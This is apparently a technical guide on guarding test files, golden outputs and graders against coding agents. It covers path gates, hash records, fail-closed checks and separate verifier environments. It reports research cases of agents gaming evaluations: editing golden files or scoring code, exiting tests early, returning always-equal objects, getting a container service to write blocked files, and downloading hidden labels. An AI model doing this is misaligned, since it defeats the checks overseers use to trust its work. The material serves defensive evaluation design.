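The settings file in the second row is the main argument against a deny-list. UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions state that a deny-list cannot block what it does not match. Whoever writes one has to think of every file that a test runner, build tool or package manager might load, including files that don't exist yet. A forgotten entry in a deny-list may go unnoticed for months, whereas one in an allow-list causes a rejected patch, which somebody will notice.

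When a patch renames a file, the gate must check both the old path and the new one. If it checks only the new path, it will miss a golden invoice being moved to an unprotected path, where the test can no longer find it. If it checks only the old path, it will miss a permitted file being moved onto a protected path. Git doesn't record renames but infers them by comparing file contents, so the same move may appear as one rename or as a deletion and an addition. The gate will reach the same decision in both cases if it checks every old and new path in the patch. This rule also covers deletions, which have only an old path.

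A symbolic link is a file that points to another, so writing to the link can change its target. The gate therefore has to find where a path leads before comparing it with the list. It must do this for the project as it was before the patch and as it would be after, because the patch may add a link or redirect an existing one. Few bug fixes need a new link, so a simpler policy is to have a person review any patch that adds or changes one.

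Git sometimes replaces a project's `.git` folder with a small file that gives the folder's real location. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already protects both this file and the folder it points to, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Two spellings can also refer to the same file. Many Windows and Mac file systems ignore case, so `Runner.ini` and `runner.ini` are one file there, though a simple text comparison treats them as different. Paths that go up to a parent folder and back down cause a similar problem. The gate should convert every path to a single standard form before checking it, and reject any path it cannot resolve.

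### When a rule blocks ordinary work

A list can also protect too much. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write verifiers, which are programs that accept or reject a proposed solution, much as a gate does. They ran each verifier on hidden solutions known to be valid or invalid. On the 47 tasks involving code changes, on average, the verifiers rejected 90.6% of the invalid patches but accepted only 40.2% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers did considerably better, at 97.5% and 78.3%, but still failed to accept about one valid patch in five.

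One of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers checked patches for a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, that made certain database queries refer to the wrong model. The verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py` or either of two other file names. Django keeps ordinary source code in `__init__.py` files, and all four valid patches fixed the bug in one of them, so the verifier rejected all four before running any code. It is reasonable to be wary of changes to an `__init__.py` file among the tests, because Python runs a file of that name when it loads a folder of code.

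GPT-6 Astra wrote another verifier for the same bug while running in different agent software. This one checked that the test files were unchanged, allowed ordinary source changes, and then ran a test for the bug and existing Django tests.

| Verifier | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Banned three file names | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Protected the tests and allowed source changes | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |

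The ban on file names gave no extra protection on these patches. The evidence is narrower than it looks in the table, because the four valid patches are superficial variations of one repair and the two verifiers differ in more than the ban. Still, the first verifier rejected the valid patches before testing any behaviour, so the ban was enough to cause the failure.

Allow-lists can fail in the same way. For a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library, two verifiers allowed source changes only in certain folders. Both left out the folder with the code for three-dimensional axes, where the four valid patches had to make a change, so both rejected all four. Whoever writes an allow-list has to predict where the fix belongs, which is often what the agent has been asked to find out.

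Three of the 16 faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues reviewed closely protected source files too broadly. Other faults included rejecting permitted tools and insisting on one format for a value. The researchers selected these cases to explain failures, so they don't show how common overly broad protection is.

Such a fault is also easy to overlook. In the Django case, the model had tried its verifier on a correct patch, an incorrect one and an empty one, and got the expected result each time. But the correct patch changed a different file, `query.py`, so it never triggered the ban. Trying more invalid patches wouldn't have exposed the fault, because even a verifier that rejects everything gives the right result on those. Yin and colleagues recommend trying several different permitted solutions, although they have not tested how well this works.

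A project with some history can test its path rules with little effort by running them on a few dozen source changes that maintainers accepted in the past and looking at each one the rules would have refused. If the rules refuse many of these changes, the list of protected paths is too broad or the project's files need rearranging. The project should also submit one forbidden change for each entry in the inventory, including a rename and a deletion.

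An allow-list that covers a module's whole folder suits a bug fix in a known module. A deny-list is usually more practical for work that may touch any part of a large project, provided someone updates it when the build or test tools change. The gate can also combine the two by allowing changes in the source folder except to files that the test runner or build tool reads as settings.

### What coding agents protect by default

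Claude Code and Codex both protect some paths by default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the full list for Claude Code, and OpenAI gives the one for Codex. Neither list includes tests or golden outputs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Paths protected by default | Git data, editor settings, shell start-up files, settings for several package managers and build tools, commit hooks, and most of its own configuration | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
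| Tests and golden outputs | Not included | Not included |
| GitHub workflow files | Not included | Not included |
| Effect of the protection | Depends on the mode: asks the user, asks a second model, refuses or allows | Read-only in the default sandbox for writable projects |

Anthropic says its list is meant to prevent accidental damage to the repository's state and to Claude's own configuration. Some entries belong to an oracle, such as the settings for pre-commit checks and a Python type checker. But neither product's default list covers any of the oracle files in the invoicing library.

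How Claude Code treats those files depends on its mode. In Manual mode, it asks before every edit, so the user at least sees a change to the golden invoice. In Auto mode, the usual starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, a second model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier's default rules block the agent from disabling the server's checks or any tests that guard security behaviour, such as access control. An invoice total isn't security behaviour, and edits to ordinary files in the working folder skip the classifier anyway, so Claude Code would approve a change to `golden_invoice.txt` automatically.

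The classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, which contains the project's standing instructions to the agent. That file isn't on the default list of protected paths either, so a project that relies on the classifier should add it to the inventory.

Users of both products can protect more. In Claude Code, they can write a deny rule, which applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all permission prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, while instructions in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md` only influence what the model tries to do. A request made in conversation is weaker still. The classifier treats "don't touch the tests" as a reason to block an edit it reviews, but the software can drop the request when it condenses a long conversation.

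OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature in Codex for the same purpose. A user can create a deny-list by making the project writable but setting the test folder to "read", which prevents commands from creating, changing, renaming or deleting anything there. A user can instead create an allow-list by making the project readable and only the source folder writable. More specific rules override broader ones, so adding a rule that makes one subfolder of the tests writable would remove that subfolder's protection.

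These rules can also fail to apply. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the new rules, including a read-only rule for the tests. In Claude Code, a user asked to approve a change to the agent's own settings can allow all such changes for the rest of the session. Neither product's rules apply to a different agent, or to a colleague's copy that is set up differently. The gate therefore has to check the changed paths in every patch itself.

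## How do integrity checks detect or undo a change to the oracle?

An integrity check compares the oracle files in the working copy with a trusted record from before the agent's session. It can detect changes that a check of the patch's paths would miss because they aren't in the patch. For example, the program under test might overwrite a golden invoice during a run.

The record usually consists of cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and the same bytes always give the same string. Changing a single byte gives an unrelated string, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files produce the same string.

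### Making and checking the record

1. Choose a trusted revision, meaning a version of the project that the maintainers accepted before the agent started, and list every protected file in it.
2. For each file, record the path, the type (ordinary file or link), the permissions and the hash of the contents.
3. Store the record where the agent cannot write, such as on the server that runs the gate.
4. After the agent has finished, and immediately before the checks run, list the protected files again and recompute the same details.
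5. Compare the two lists for missing, added and changed files.
6. Run the checks only if there are none. Treat any error along the way, such as an unreadable file, as a mismatch.

Let R(p) be the recorded details of path p and W(p) its present details, and let P_R and P_W be the two sets of paths. Step 5 then computes:

- missing = P_R ∖ P_W
- added = P_W ∖ P_R
- changed = {p ∈ P_R ∩ P_W : R(p) ≠ W(p)}

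A file's type and permissions matter because two files with the same contents can behave differently. A link to an identical copy of the golden invoice gives the right hash today, but the copy may change later. A test script that loses its execute permission may not run.

Suppose that after a session on the invoicing library, the golden total is 64.46, `runner.ini` is missing and there is a new file called `test_tax.py`. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

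| Path | Trusted record | Before the checks run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_invoice.py` | `8c1f…` | `8c1f…` | Unchanged |
| `golden_invoice.txt` | `41d7…` | `e90b…` | Changed |
| `runner.ini` | `5a62…` | None | Missing |
| `checks.yml` | `b374…` | `b374…` | Unchanged |
| `test_tax.py` | None | `07ce…` | Added |

Comparing file sizes would have missed the edit to the golden invoice, because 64.46 takes up as much space as 64.47. The hash detects the edit, but it doesn't show which character changed or which total is right. Finding that out also requires the old file.

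Step 4 has to search the project again to find added files, because a program that checks only the files on the old list would miss `test_tax.py`. One command-line tool that protects tests from coding agents is testwall. According to its documentation, its `verify` command fails if any file was modified or deleted, but the documentation doesn't cover added files. The tool's default patterns match test code and some common settings files but not golden outputs. In the invoicing library, they would match only `test_invoice.py`, so the user would have to list the other three files.

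An agent may add a test file without trying to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent fixing a Django bug that acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then added a new test file to the test folder so it could run the test. A strict comparison would flag that file even if it only reproduced the bug. A project can avoid many of these false alarms by giving the agent a separate folder for its own tests and excluding that folder from the gate.

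Git can also cause false alarms. It can convert line endings when it copies a project to a Windows machine, which changes the hash of every converted file. It tracks whether a file is executable but not its other permissions, so these can differ between machines. The gate should make both lists in the same kind of environment, or hash the contents as Git stores them.

### Report, restore or score with a pristine copy

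After finding a mismatch, the gate can report it and continue, restore the original files, or score the program with an untouched copy of them instead of the workspace version. In the table, the agent has changed the golden total to 64.46 without fixing the rounding bug.

| Response | Result of the invoice test | The edited golden file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Passes, with a warning | Stays in the workspace | Someone has to read and act on the warning |
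| Restore | Fails | Disappears from the workspace | Copying old files back doesn't remove new ones |
| Score with a pristine copy | Fails | Stays in the workspace but doesn't affect the score | The edit may still reach the project with the patch |

Reporting test changes suits projects where people already review every one. *Contributing*, the contributor guide for the software project OLM, describes a manifest that lists every test function with a short hash of its body. If a pull request adds, removes or changes a test, the manifest changes too, so reviewers have one place to look. The hash covers only the function's body, so it would not reveal a change to a golden file that the function reads.

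Reports can also create a lot of work for reviewers. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni, Cui and colleagues (2026) searched a small coding agent's runs for signs of cheating, such as editing test files or looking at earlier commits. A simple pattern search flagged 21.3% of the runs. A majority vote of three language models confirmed attempted reward hacking in 2.5% of all runs, mostly attempts to weaken a graded test. At those rates, a reviewer would read eight or nine flagged runs for each confirmed attempt.

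Sordoni and colleagues also give some evidence for restoring the original tests. When an agent's patch would have overwritten the tests used for scoring, their system put the originals back. They found no attempted hack that earned a pass, but the model judges checked only the attempts that the pattern search had flagged, so the count would leave out any method the search missed.

The `run` command in testwall restores the test files from a saved snapshot before starting the tests, and `accept` rejects the result if the checksums don't match. The documentation overstates what this achieves. It says that cheating falls to near zero when tests are read-only, but Zhong and colleagues found a drop that large only when tests were hidden. It also says the tool catches special-cased inputs, which hashing the tests can't detect.

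Rejecting every mismatch can fail correct programs that would pass if the tests were restored or a pristine copy were used for scoring. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini CLI's programs were correct even in the runs where it had deleted or edited the testing script, so rejecting every mismatch would have failed them all.

However, scoring with a pristine copy only shows whether the program works. If the patch includes the altered golden invoice, merging the patch still puts the wrong total, 64.46, into the project, and the next session will start from that total. The gate therefore also needs a rule for handling the rest of the patch.

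### Where to keep the record

If the record is stored beside the files it describes, an agent that can change the golden total to 64.46 can also update the golden file's recorded hash, and the comparison then succeeds. testwall keeps its manifest and snapshot in the project's `.testwall` folder. It makes the test files read-only, but an agent running under the same user account can normally make them writable again. The snapshot protects against an agent that edits only the test files, which is probably the most common case, but not against one that also edits the snapshot.

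This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. OLM's project has a script that regenerates the manifest after an intentional change to the tests, and one of its tests fails if the manifest is out of date. An agent that sees this failure may well run the script, just as it might regenerate a golden invoice it believes is stale. OLM tells contributors to review the diff before committing it, so the protection comes from the reviewer.

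Phoenix, in *Edit-Locking Hand-Crafted Logic with Agent Hooks*, stores the hash even closer to the code it protects, in a comment above each finished function. The server recomputes these hashes for every change. To alter a function on purpose, a developer updates both the code and the hash, and labels the commit as an unlock. The check makes an accidental edit hard to merge, but a patch that updates both the code and the hash will pass it. Only a reviewer can then notice that nobody authorised the unlock.

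The 60 software-engineering tasks in the benchmark from *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) use a language-model grader that runs in the agent's container after the agent has finished. Before using the grader program, the benchmark compares its hash with that of the official release, which the agent cannot change.

For projects that use Git, a commit's identifier can serve as the record because it is a hash that depends on the contents of every file in that commit. The gate needs to keep the identifier outside the agent's reach and fetch the files from a repository that the agent cannot write to. It should not rely on the agent's own copy of the repository to determine what has changed. Heiner and colleagues capture changes without trusting the repository's Git configuration, because hooks or ignore rules there could hide an edit. Phoenix's hook for the Cursor editor restores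 a locked file from the Git data in the working copy, which is convenient for undoing accidents, but an agent that can edit the file may also be able to alter that data.

### The gap between checking and running

A matching hash shows only what a file contained when the gate read it. If the gate hashes the golden invoice at 10:00 and the test reads it at 10:01, any process still running in the workspace has a minute to change it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability.

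Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, study the same fault in agents that check a file or a web response and then act after it has changed. They built a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three countermeasures, including monitoring the checked state for changes. Together, the countermeasures reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%, so most remained. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the subject, this one and a study of browser agents. Neither is about test files. The problem is easier for a gate, because it controls when the checks start.

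The gate can close the gap by hashing the same copy that the checks will use. It first stops every process that the agent left running. It then copies the protected files to a place where the agent cannot write, hashes that copy, and runs the checks from it. Heiner and colleagues stop leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and after the grader finishes. The second stop is useful because the checks execute the agent's code, which can start new processes.

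The hook Phoenix wrote for Claude Code checks locked functions too early to catch the first forbidden edit. It runs before each edit and hashes the locked functions in the file on disk. The edit hasn't happened yet, so the hashes match and the hook allows it. The hook then blocks the next edit to the file, even if the agent is trying to undo the damage. When the whole file is locked, the hook blocks edits correctly because it only needs to find the lock marker. When only single functions are locked, the check on the server has to catch the first edit.

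### Changes in memory

Even with no gap, file hashes detect only changes to files. When the test runner loads `test_invoice.py`, it works from a copy in memory. If `invoice.py` runs in the same process, it can alter the loaded test code or the runner itself without changing any file on disk. Hashing the files again after the run would catch a program that overwrote the golden invoice and left it that way, but not a change that existed only in memory.

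*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* examines three ways submitted code can pass pytest undeservedly. One adds a settings file, which a manifest check would detect if the check covers added files. Another ends the test process early, and the third returns an object that counts as equal to anything. These last two happen while the program runs and don't change the original test files.

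To audit its results, the paper uses a second, stricter evaluator. This evaluator loads the program in an isolated process, calls the required function directly instead of using pytest, and compares the returned values as text. This blocks all three methods, but the evaluator can also fail a submission for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore confirm a case only if they find one of the methods in the code, the ordinary evaluator passes the submission and the strict one fails it. For similar protection, a gate has to run the program somewhere separate from the code that scores it.

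### An experiment with four levels of protection

Atinafu and Cohen measured the benefits and drawbacks of pristine scoring in RewardHackingAgents, a machine-learning benchmark with three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. Each episode started in a fresh workspace and ran under one of four sets of rules, called regimes.

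A scripted attacker tried to change the scoring code and to read held-out test data during training. It made 120 attempts per regime with each of two models, and the results were identical for both.

| Regime | Code that determines the score | Held-out data during training | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted data leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mutable` | The workspace version | Readable | 100% | 100% |
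| `evalhashlock` | A pristine external copy | Readable | 0% | 100% |
| `train_deny` | The workspace version | Blocked | 100% | 0% |
| `full_locked` | A pristine external copy | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

The hash in `evalhashlock` only records that the scoring code has changed, and the pristine copy determines the score. In the two regimes that use the pristine copy, the system also replaces the agent's reported score with the trusted one, so the 0% for tampering follows from the design. The result confirms that the mechanism worked as intended against these scripts. It doesn't cover attacks on the operating system, which the study excludes, or tampering that never touches the scoring code.

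Atinafu and Cohen then checked for false alarms with an agent that made no changes. None of the 120 episodes in any of the eight conditions (four regimes with two models) produced one, though with that many episodes a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. More importantly, an agent that edits nothing is an easy test. It shows that the detectors don't raise alarms at random, but not whether they would flag an agent that reformats the scoring script or fixes a real fault in it.

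The same runs do show why it is useful to check hashes as well as compare scores. With editable scoring code, the reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 episodes for TinyLlama and 4 of 120 for Qwen, though the agent had done nothing. A detector using only the scores would have counted these as tampering. The study labels them inconclusive because neither the hash of the scoring code nor the file access log showed any sign of interference.

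Unscripted agents whose prompt asked only for a better score tried to tamper with the scoring code in half of the episodes. Where the code was editable, every attempt seems to have succeeded, since half of the episodes were compromised. No attempt succeeded against pristine scoring. The logs show no attempts to read held-out data, but the logging can miss reads by other programs that an agent starts.

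The paper reports an attempt rate of 0.5 for both models, but this may reflect how one agent was built, so it's unsafe to conclude that agents in general tamper half the time. The runs pooled equal numbers of two types of agent, `naive_hf` and `instruction_hf`. If one type always edited the scoring script and the other never did, the pooled rate would be exactly 0.5. If each episode instead had an independent 50% chance of an attempt, exactly 120 attempts in 240 episodes would occur only about 5% of the time. The abstract gives the rate as "approximately" 50%, so rounding may hide some variation, and the paper doesn't report separate rates for the two agents.

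The definition of an attempt is also broad, because it includes any patch to the main scoring script, whatever the agent's intent. Reported scores did tend to exceed the trusted ones when the code was editable, so many of the edits affected the score. But both models are far weaker than current coding agents, and a weak model may rewrite the wrong file out of confusion.

Full protection added about 2% to the median running time when the agent made no changes. With unscripted agents, pristine scoring added 25–31%, while blocking data access on its own added a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the 25–31% to extra evaluations and trusted recalculation of the score. Hashing a few test files takes a fraction of a second, so in an ordinary software project most of the added time would come from running the test suite again. That could be much less or much more than 25% of a session, depending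 on how long the suite takes.

### Failing closed

A gate can have perfect copies of every oracle file and still accept a bad patch because it treats an incomplete run as a pass. Gates often check for failures and accept the patch if they find none. To fail closed, a gate has to check for evidence of success and reject the patch if any is missing.

If a mistake in the server's start command points the test runner at an empty folder, the runner collects zero tests, none fail, and some runners report that as success. The gate should take the names of the expected tests from the trusted revision and require each of those tests to pass. Requiring only a minimum number of tests is a weaker check, because new trivial tests could make up for a missing one.

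A crashed runner can also leave a misleading log. If the invoicing library has 40 tests and the runner crashes after the third, the log may contain three passes and no failures. Checking the log against the list of expected tests catches this too, because 37 results are missing. Likewise, the strict evaluator in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* counts an individual call as a failure if the program stops before returning a valid value.

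A missing result file can also be mistaken for a pass, because a script that searches it for the word "failed" finds nothing. An old result file is worse, since it may contain a complete set of passes from an earlier run. The gate should delete any existing file before the run and have the new one written where the agent has no access. Heiner and colleagues flag any reward file that exists before grading starts, and take the grade from the grader's own output instead of a file that the agent could modify.

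An integrity check needs to block a change when it finds a mismatch or can't finish checking. testwall has a report-only mode that always signals success, which is useful to a person reading the report but would make an automatic gate accept every mismatch. Phoenix sets `failClosed` on his Cursor hook so that a crash in the hook doesn't let an edit through. His Claude Code hook is less strict. If it finds no file path in its input, it exits with success and the edit goes ahead.

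A gate that fails closed will sometimes block a correct patch because of a full disk or a network fault. In their benchmark, Heiner and colleagues instead discard runs that end in an error or hit the five-hour limit, run them again, and leave them out of the pass rate if no attempt gives a valid grade. That makes sense for comparing models, since counting a server fault as a model's failure would distort the results. A gate can also rerun the checks, but it should keep the patch out until a complete run passes, and limit the number of reruns so that an unreliable test doesn't eventually pass by luck.

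The gate should also report why it refused the patch. If the agent receives only a general failure message, it can't distinguish a failed invoice test, which is a reason to edit `invoice.py`, from a runner that crashed and produced no results. It may then start changing correct code to fix a problem on the server.

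## Does it help to run the checks where the agent cannot write?

Yes, most of the exploits that researchers have recorded would fail if the checks ran somewhere the agent could not write. Isolation doesn't help if the gate treats a crash as a pass, or if the tests measure the wrong thing. The submitted program also has to run, and it can interfere with anything that runs beside it.

Four arrangements are common, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. A project can combine them.

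| Arrangement | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only test files | The file system or the container's settings | Everything else the run loads, such as installed packages |
| An agent account without write permission | The operating system | Privileged services that act on the agent's behalf |
| Tests hidden until the agent stops | The program that manages the run and adds the tests afterwards | Published copies of the answers, and anything the agent left behind |
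| A separate verifier environment | The boundary between two containers or virtual machines, and a list of files to copy across | Harmful content in the copied files, including the program itself |

### How each arrangement works

A read-only mount protects test files better than file permissions, which the agent can usually undo if its account owns the files. The container's settings make the test folder unwritable, and a process inside the container can't change that without special privileges. But the mount covers only that folder, so an agent could still make failing tests pass by altering the installed test runner, without editing a test file such as `test_invoice.py`.

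Some systems keep the original files read-only and store all changes in a separate layer on top. The agent sees an ordinary writable project, and deleting the layer restores the original. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) uses such layers to reset projects between runs. A reset undoes tampering, but tests that run before it still use the agent's version of the files.

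If the agent runs as one user and another user owns the tests, the agent can't restore its own write access. But if the test runner executes the agent's `invoice.py` under the trusted account, that code gains the account's permissions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, avoids this by running the agent's code under an account that can't write the score file or read the expected outputs. Its verifier also rebuilds the program from source, so it ignores any compiled files left in the workspace.

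Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that bypassed an account restriction. It could not write to the folder for graded answers, but it discovered that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container, and it had that service write the file. A later check rejected the file, and the run scored zero. The flaw was in the sandbox software, so it wasn't visible in any of the task's own files, and every benchmark with the same sandbox configuration had it.

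Hiding the tests until the agent stops prevents it from editing them or writing code to fit them. For example, Heiner and colleagues copy their grading rubric into the container only after the agent's turn ends. But the answers may also exist elsewhere, such as in a project's Git history, which Yang and colleagues reduce to a single commit so the agent can't look up the real fix. In a second set of tasks, they search the agent's folder for the grader and the reference output before the run, and abort if they find either.

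Those precautions don't stop an agent from getting the answers online. In a task from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. According to Zheng and colleagues, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests. The verifier was isolated, but nothing in the submitted file showed where the answers had come from.

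A separate verifier environment runs the checks in a different container or virtual machine from the agent's. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks in containers, added this option in May 2026. The task author lists the files to copy from the agent's sandbox to the verifier's, and everything else stays behind, including altered packages and background processes. For the invoicing library, the list would contain only `invoice.py`, and the verifier would have its own copies of the other four files.

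If the list of files to copy named the whole project folder, the copy would include a changed `golden_invoice.txt`. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) therefore treats the list as part of the defence. Its method drafts the list automatically by running a known correct solution and recording which files change. Another correct solution may need a different file, so a person should review the draft.

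### Six mechanisms used alone

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much each kind of isolation would achieve, using a corpus they built for BenchShield. They selected 456 agent runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each selected run, and 314 (69%) contained reward hacking.

The 69% is a share of a selected corpus, not a rate among all runs. The corpus includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited as well as ones that occurred naturally. Dividing 314 by 31,000 wouldn't give the overall rate either, because the annotators didn't label the remaining runs.

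The corpus is more useful for studying how exploits work. Agents usually did legitimate work before trying an exploit, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run. Many exploits had several steps, such as gaining control of a trusted file and then using it to supply a false result. Zheng and colleagues sorted the steps by which of seven conditions, called integrity dimensions, they violated.

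| Dimension | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observation integrity | The agent cannot see protected information | The agent reads the expected totals for hidden orders |
| Authority integrity | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the scoring side | The agent edits `runner.ini` |
| Handoff integrity | Only declared outputs reach the checks | An extra settings file arrives along with `invoice.py` |
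| Reward provenance | The result comes from the trusted scoring procedure | The gate reads a result file that the agent wrote |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, skipped checks and malformed outputs count as failures | The runner crashes and the gate accepts the patch |
| Release and reset integrity | Logs, feedback and leftover files neither reveal protected information nor affect later runs | An error log shows a hidden total to the next agent |
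| Semantic adequacy | A pass means what the task's author intended | All tests pass, but orders that no test covers get wrong totals |

They then checked whether each of six isolation mechanisms, on its own, would have made each recorded exploit impossible. They counted results by task package, the set of files that define a task. A mechanism got credit for a package on a given dimension only if it would have blocked every recorded exploit in that package that violated the dimension.

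| Mechanism used alone | Exposed task packages it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Separate verifier environment | 82–95% on each of the first four dimensions |
| Hiding the verifier's files until the checks run | Most of the separate verifier's effect on observation |
| Agent account with limited permissions | About half on observation and on authority |
| Read-only task files | About a third on authority |
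| Restricting system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Blocking network access | 2% |

Only the separate verifier fully closed any routes in handoff, provenance, or release and reset. Read-only files narrowed the handoff and provenance routes without closing them, because the agent could still pass harmful content to the checks in other ways.

No mechanism affected failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the verifier interprets a result, and moving the verifier to another machine doesn't change that. Semantic adequacy requires better tests. For example, *Multi-step SWE* has a web page layout task in which one display setting is correct for most elements. A program that always outputs this setting would get many values right, so the verifier gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

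These percentages show what would have happened to past exploits. Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents behind each barrier, so the figures don't account for agents finding another route. The 2% figure for blocking the network also depends heavily on the corpus, in which most exploits were local. It would probably be higher for tasks whose answers are online, since CAISI found agents looking up newer versions of the code they had to repair.

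### When the submitted program runs beside the tests

A separate verifier usually has to run the agent's program, which brings the agent's code into the protected environment. In one task in the BenchShield corpus, an agent had to write a program that planned movements for a two-legged robot. The agent changed only files it was allowed to change, but the program it wrote would alter the verifier's model of the robot during the check, making the body nearly massless so that almost any movement would pass.

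A declared output that looks like data can pose the same risk, because loading some file formats can run code. The annotators found this pattern repeatedly. A verifier should therefore accept only formats it can read without running code, unless the task calls for a program.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier to a separate container and then hardened it repeatedly. The strongest attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. This is compatible with the 82–95% that Zheng and colleagues report for a separate verifier, because Zheng's figures concern exploits that agents had already tried, while Zeng's attacker could study the new defence and adapt.

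Houlamy and colleagues respond by also separating the place where the program runs from the place that judges its output. Applied to the invoicing library, their system, SplitBench, would work as follows:

1. A fresh environment receives `invoice.py` and an order, but not the expected total.
2. A small helper program runs `invoice.py` on the order and returns the printed invoice.
3. A trusted grader elsewhere checks that the reply has the right format and size, then compares it with the expected invoice.
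4. The system destroys the environment and creates another for the next test.

`invoice.py` passes only if it returns the correct total. A crash or a malformed reply counts as a failure. The grader ignores any report of success from `invoice.py`, so the code can't pass that way even if it takes over the whole environment.

This protection depends on keeping the expected total secret. In an ordinary project the agent has probably read `golden_invoice.txt`, so the program could return 64.47 for the sample order without calculating it. The gate would also need orders that the agent has never seen.

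To test the design, Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks. On attempts by ordinary agents, SplitBench's results matched those of the original graders 98.7% of the time. The researchers then had agents attack the converted tasks with access to the grading code but not to the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the attempts it accepted exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

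Of 429 attacks written during the conversions, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. This result is less informative than it looks, because SplitBench's zero was guaranteed: the researchers admitted a converted task to the study only if it rejected all its attacks.

### What a transcript leaves out

Separate infrastructure can also keep records that the agent cannot edit, such as which files reached the verifier and where the final result came from. Zheng and colleagues used 144 runs to test whether such records help to identify reward hacking. Of these, 34 ran a task's reference solution, 50 came from agents steered towards an honest solution on tasks with a known weakness, and 60 replayed recorded exploits.

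With the infrastructure's records, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs (87.5%), and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. Its accuracy would be 84% if the undecided runs counted as errors. It didn't certify any exploited run as clean, though in two cases it reported only that the task was vulnerable when the agent had exploited it.

A language model that received only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome was 36% accurate at telling reward hacking from honest runs, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Transcripts omit important facts. For instance, they show that an agent tried to change a file, but often not whether the verifier ever used that file.

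Still, the gap between 36% and 96% probably overstates the value of the extra records. The researchers tested the transcript-only model on a separate sample, and its 36% score was below chance, which suggests that the sample contained many misleading cases. Language-model judges did better in *EvilGenie* and in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

The part of BenchShield that checks recorded events needs no language model and takes under two minutes, so a project could run it on every patch. The full analysis, in which several language models review the evidence, costs $5–10 per run.

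### Adding the tests after the agent stops

Yang and colleagues set out to compare different sets of tools for coding agents. To make the comparison fair, they needed to keep the grading tests away from the agents, which could write anywhere in the project. For 100 SWE-bench tasks, they used this procedure:

1. The agent's process exits. If it is still running after 60 minutes, the system stops it along with the processes it started, and records a failure.
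2. The system restores every existing file that the held-out tests will modify, which discards the agent's edits to those files.
3. It removes any file the agent created at a path where the held-out tests will add a new file.
4. It applies the held-out tests to the project as a patch.
5. It asks pytest to list the tests without running them. An empty list counts as a failure.
6. It runs the tests.

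If the patch in step 4 doesn't apply, the system records a failure, with the conflict as the reason. Scoring the project anyway would mean trusting a mixture of the agent's files and the held-out tests.

Suppose the held-out tests for the invoicing library include a changed `test_invoice.py` and a new `test_tax.py`. The agent has loosened the tests in `test_invoice.py` and created its own `test_tax.py`. Step 2 restores `test_invoice.py`, step 3 removes the agent's `test_tax.py`, and step 4 installs the held-out versions of both.

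The procedure restores only the files that the held-out tests modify. If the agent had also changed `runner.ini`, that change would survive and could stop some of the tests from running. Step 5 would catch this only if no tests were left, so a gate should compare the list with the names of the expected tests.

The system also takes the original files from the current commit in the project's repository. If an agent commits its edits, that commit may contain them. A gate that adopts this procedure should restore the files from its own copy instead.

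*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicts differently. The benchmark's 120 tasks each require coordinated changes to at least two repositories. The evaluator starts with clean copies of the original projects and adds the agent's changes. If the agent has edited a file that the held-out tests also change, the evaluator can build the test version from the original in a temporary folder, then copy it over the agent's version.

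The evaluator never merges its tests with the agent's edits to the same file, so those edits can't cause a conflict. This makes an agent that added a harmless test less likely to fail because of it. If the evaluator can't install its tests for some other reason, the run can't count as a success. A missing or invalid test result also fails the task.

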